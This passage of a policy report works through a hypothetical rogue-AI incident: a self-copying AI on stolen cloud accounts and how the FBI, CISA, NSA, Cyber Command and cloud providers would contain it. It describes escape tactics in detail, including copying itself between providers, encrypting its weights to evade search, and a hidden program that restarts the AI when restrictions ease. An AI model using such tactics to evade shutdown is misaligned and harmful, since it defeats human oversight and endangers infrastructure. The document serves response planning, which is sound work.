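By 2 p.m. the providers have located all 11 copies. They agree to cut them all off at 2:30, because a copy left running could send itself to another stolen account in 13 minutes. The FBI can help them agree on a time, but it should leave the decision to suspend accounts to the providers.

The FBI also has to decide which machines it needs a warrant for. The Denver company has agreed to share everything in its account. Two other customers haven't answered their phones, so agents ask a judge for a warrant to get copies of their machines. The providers don't have to wait for the warrant before disconnecting the machines.

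CISA should draft a request for military help that afternoon, even if it will probably throw the draft away. The Defense Department could take days to approve the request, and CISA won't know until evening whether the shutdown has worked.

### One day: check whether the AI is really gone

On Tuesday morning the known copies are off, and officials have to decide whether to lift the restrictions on renting chips. They should keep them, because the providers are still searching for files with the same hash values as the AI's weights, and some victims haven't changed their stolen passwords.

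Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, and warns that relaxing containment too early recreates the original danger. In his hypothetical example, an AI splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that officials are relaxing their measures, it restarts the AI. He acknowledges that the restarted AI might run very slowly. But the example is still a good reason not to announce the end of restrictions before the search is finished.

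Investigators also need to know whether anyone directed the AI. The Boston company gives the FBI the AI's original instructions, and the NSA searches the foreign intelligence it already holds for signs that a foreign government was involved.

### Three days: decide how long to keep looking

By Thursday morning the FBI has checked that its copies of the disks are readable, so the providers can erase the machines and rent them out again. Agents notify the owners named in the warrant.

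Ending the search would be premature. OpenAI needed nine days on systems it controlled, so three days without any sign of a copy at four separate companies are weak evidence that none remains. The providers should keep checking unusual chip rentals for several weeks, which takes little effort.

### If cooperation fails or the facts change

The table compares this cooperative case with three harder ones. All the times are estimates.

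| Version | Who acts | Authority | Who approves | Approval time | What the NSA and Cyber Command may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | The four providers | Their contracts and control of the hardware | Each provider's security manager | 15 minutes to 1 hour | NSA experts may advise the FBI or CISA on request. Cyber Command protects military networks. |
| The Ohio provider can't find every copy | The provider and CISA, with the FBI if a customer refuses | Consent or a warrant | The provider and affected customers, or a judge. The Defense Department approves military help. | 3 to 12 hours for a warrant, 1 to 3 days for military help | NSA experts may help the FBI study copied disks. Cyber Command may advise the provider's engineers. |
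| A foreign state is steering the AI | The providers and the FBI at home, the NSA and possibly Cyber Command abroad | Contracts and warrants at home, FISA and Executive Order 12333 for surveillance, and section 1642 or 1511 for an operation abroad | The attorney general for emergency surveillance, the president for an operation abroad (with the defense secretary under section 1642) | 6 to 24 hours for surveillance, 1 day to several weeks for an operation | The NSA may monitor the foreign service abroad, and its machines in the United States if FISA's tests are met. Cyber Command may disable the service's machines abroad. |
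| The AI reaches a military network | Cyber Command on that network, the providers elsewhere | The military's duty to defend its own systems, and the providers' contracts | The commander responsible for the network, and each provider | Minutes to 1 hour | The NSA may help if it is a national security system. Cyber Command may remove the AI there, but needs a separate legal basis to enter a private server. |

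**The Ohio provider can't find every copy.** After the 2:30 shutdown, someone at an Ohio address is still using the stolen passwords. The AI has encrypted its weights there, and the provider's search has missed them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses this problem in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents kept moving among short-lived machines and any single host might have recorded only part of what they did. Researchers haven't established which detection methods would find most of the agents in such a group, or how many false alarms those methods would cause. If 20,000 of the provider's customers rent suitable chips, a method that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would give the staff about 200 innocent accounts to check.

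The provider should first compare its records with those from Virginia and Oregon, which may show the addresses the missing copy has contacted. CISA sends its request to the Defense Department on Monday evening, and a Cyber Command team might start work between Tuesday and Thursday. A private incident response firm could probably start on Monday night.

At 2 p.m. the FBI learns that a server the NSA has linked to Chinese intelligence is sending commands to a copy of the AI in Oregon. This is important evidence that a foreign state is steering the AI, but it isn't proof, because the AI could have hijacked that server too.

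*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND, a research organization, that explored how officials might react to such uncertainty. Current and former officials and analysts played senior members of the National Security Council. They faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned in the second half that rogue AI agents were responsible. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas stopping a rogue AI would require China's rapid cooperation. They couldn't easily prepare for both, so they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

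Shutting down the American copies is one of those steps, so the providers should go ahead at 2:30. The NSA might want the Oregon copy left running to learn more about its operators. If the provider can block the copy's attacks and any attempt to spread, a senior official could ask for a short delay, but the operators might notice. If the provider can't block both, the intelligence is unlikely to be worth the risk.

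If the evidence holds up, the NSA can monitor the Chinese service abroad without waiting for a new order, while the attorney general considers emergency surveillance in Oregon. Cyber Command can also plan an operation against the service's machines in China, in case the attack meets the conditions of section 1642. This planning should not delay the shutdown in Oregon.

**The AI reaches a military network.** The Oregon copy uses a stolen password to enter an Air Force logistics system, which runs in cloud space the military rents from the Virginia provider. Cyber Command can immediately remove the AI from that space, block traffic from Oregon and ask the Oregon provider to disconnect the source.

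Some officers may propose disabling the Oregon server themselves, but section 394 probably wouldn't allow it. The provider would probably have disconnected the server before the lawyers finished their review. The attack would make it harder for CISA to borrow a team for Ohio, because Cyber Command would need its people to defend the Air Force. CISA should therefore have a private firm ready.

### How the response could go wrong

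The response to the Ohio problem could easily start too late. If the AI has returned twice after the provider removed it and CISA still hasn't started drafting a request, the agency is already late, because a request sent at noon on Tuesday might not bring a team until Friday.

The agencies may also disagree about who leads. The Virginia provider might notice first, when the FBI and CISA separately ask it for the same logs or an officer at Fort Meade starts telling it which machines to switch off. The confusion could waste time and create a legal problem. A military team helping CISA with the owner's consent couldn't simply continue under the FBI's warrant if the owner withdrew that consent. The FBI and CISA should name one contact for each provider in the first hour.

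A careless operation could destroy evidence or harm other customers, and officials can often see the danger in the written plan. A plan to "wipe" a machine isn't ready until it lists what else is running there. Someone should check that the copied disks open before anyone erases the originals, and ask whether a hospital or another essential service uses the same account. If customers with no connection to the AI begin reporting failures, the team should stop and find out why.

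Finally, the Americans might forget the copy in Frankfurt. Obvious signs of this mistake are a shutdown list with only American addresses and new traffic from Germany using stolen passwords after 2:30. Over a link of the same speed, the Frankfurt copy could return to Virginia in 13 minutes. If the German provider doesn't answer, the FBI should contact the German police before anyone considers a military operation there.

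### What published plans offer

Researchers were studying this problem before the July attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI emergencies, including loss of control, and borrowed ideas from counterterrorism and pandemic planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

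The Virginia provider would face that problem at 9 a.m. Criminals often steal cloud accounts, and most thefts don't need to be reported to the federal government. A workable rule might be to call the FBI and CISA whenever an AI has copied itself to a second company's systems without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception, and urges organizations to agree on their responses in advance. Those signs would probably help the Boston company more than the Virginia provider, which at first sees only an odd order for chips.

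Gruetzemacher goes further in matching the response to the danger. His Class 0 measures affect at most about one data center. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure such as electricity. Because that would cause catastrophic harm, he would reserve them for threats to humanity's survival or its control of its future.

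The invented case doesn't fit this scale well. The AI is in four data centers, which suggests Class 1, but the providers only need to suspend a few accounts in each. Gruetzemacher expects that incidents beyond one data center will usually require much wider restrictions. Officials who only counted data centers could overreact here, though his expectation may be right for an AI on thousands of machines. He also acknowledges that his framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, so it offers little help with the Frankfurt copy.

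RAND has also studied much more drastic measures, meant for a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools. The first two would do far more damage than the AI in this case. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. They aren't sure it's feasible once an AI has spread widely across personal computers, so acting in the first hours is especially valuable.

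Vermeer's third option includes what Gruetzemacher calls a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for the rogue AI and destroy it. The government may already have models that could be adapted for this. Reporting in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. But Gruetzemacher warns that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was chasing, so the government could lose control of it as well. The same legal limits would apply if the government sent an AI into the Denver company's server instead of a human team.

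*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article summarizing IAPS research, discusses that danger in relation to "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could do work that now takes dozens of experienced hackers several months. An AI built to defeat other people's defenses might also be good at resisting its operators. The article recommends that senior officials approve high-risk offensive operations with such agents and put the risks in writing. In the hypothetical case, that review would take longer than asking the providers to disconnect the machines.

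### Preparations that would save time

CISA could draft most of its request for military help before any incident, leaving blanks for the company, the servers and the cost. That might save several hours on Monday but wouldn't shorten the Defense Department's review. The secretary of defense could shorten that review by deciding in advance which officials may approve a small team that only advises a provider's engineers. Approval might then take hours instead of days.

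Standing agreements with cloud providers would speed up the search for the AI. Participants in RAND's exercises recognized that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. An agreement could list contacts who can be reached at night and include the permission forms a military team would need. Providers could also ask customers for advance permission to share an intruder's files with the FBI and CISA if someone hijacks the customer's account to run an AI, so that the FBI would need fewer warrants. American officials should make similar arrangements with the German authorities, so that the first call to Frankfurt reaches someone who can act.

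Joint exercises would help most with the first hour, when people have to decide whom to call and who leads. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, and RAND's participants wanted rules of engagement for rogue AI and a plan for shutting down selected systems. An exercise based on this case should include the cloud providers and have one of them refuse to cooperate. Officials should also time each approval to replace estimates like those in the tables with measured times.

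Some of the largest time savings would come before anyone calls the government. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply, and thinks companies could introduce them now with little political difficulty. For example, a cloud provider could pause a first order for dozens of high-end chips until the customer confirmed it by phone. That would inconvenience some honest customers, but it might have stopped this AI on Saturday night. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes decoy systems that attract malicious agents and reveal how they work, as well as AI tools that sort through security alerts. Either might have led the Virginia provider to the first copy before Monday morning.

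Preparation would do less to speed up the search for a foreign operator. The NSA could agree with the FBI on how to share evidence quickly, but analysts would still have to work out whether someone was using the Chinese server to control the AI or the AI had hijacked that server too.
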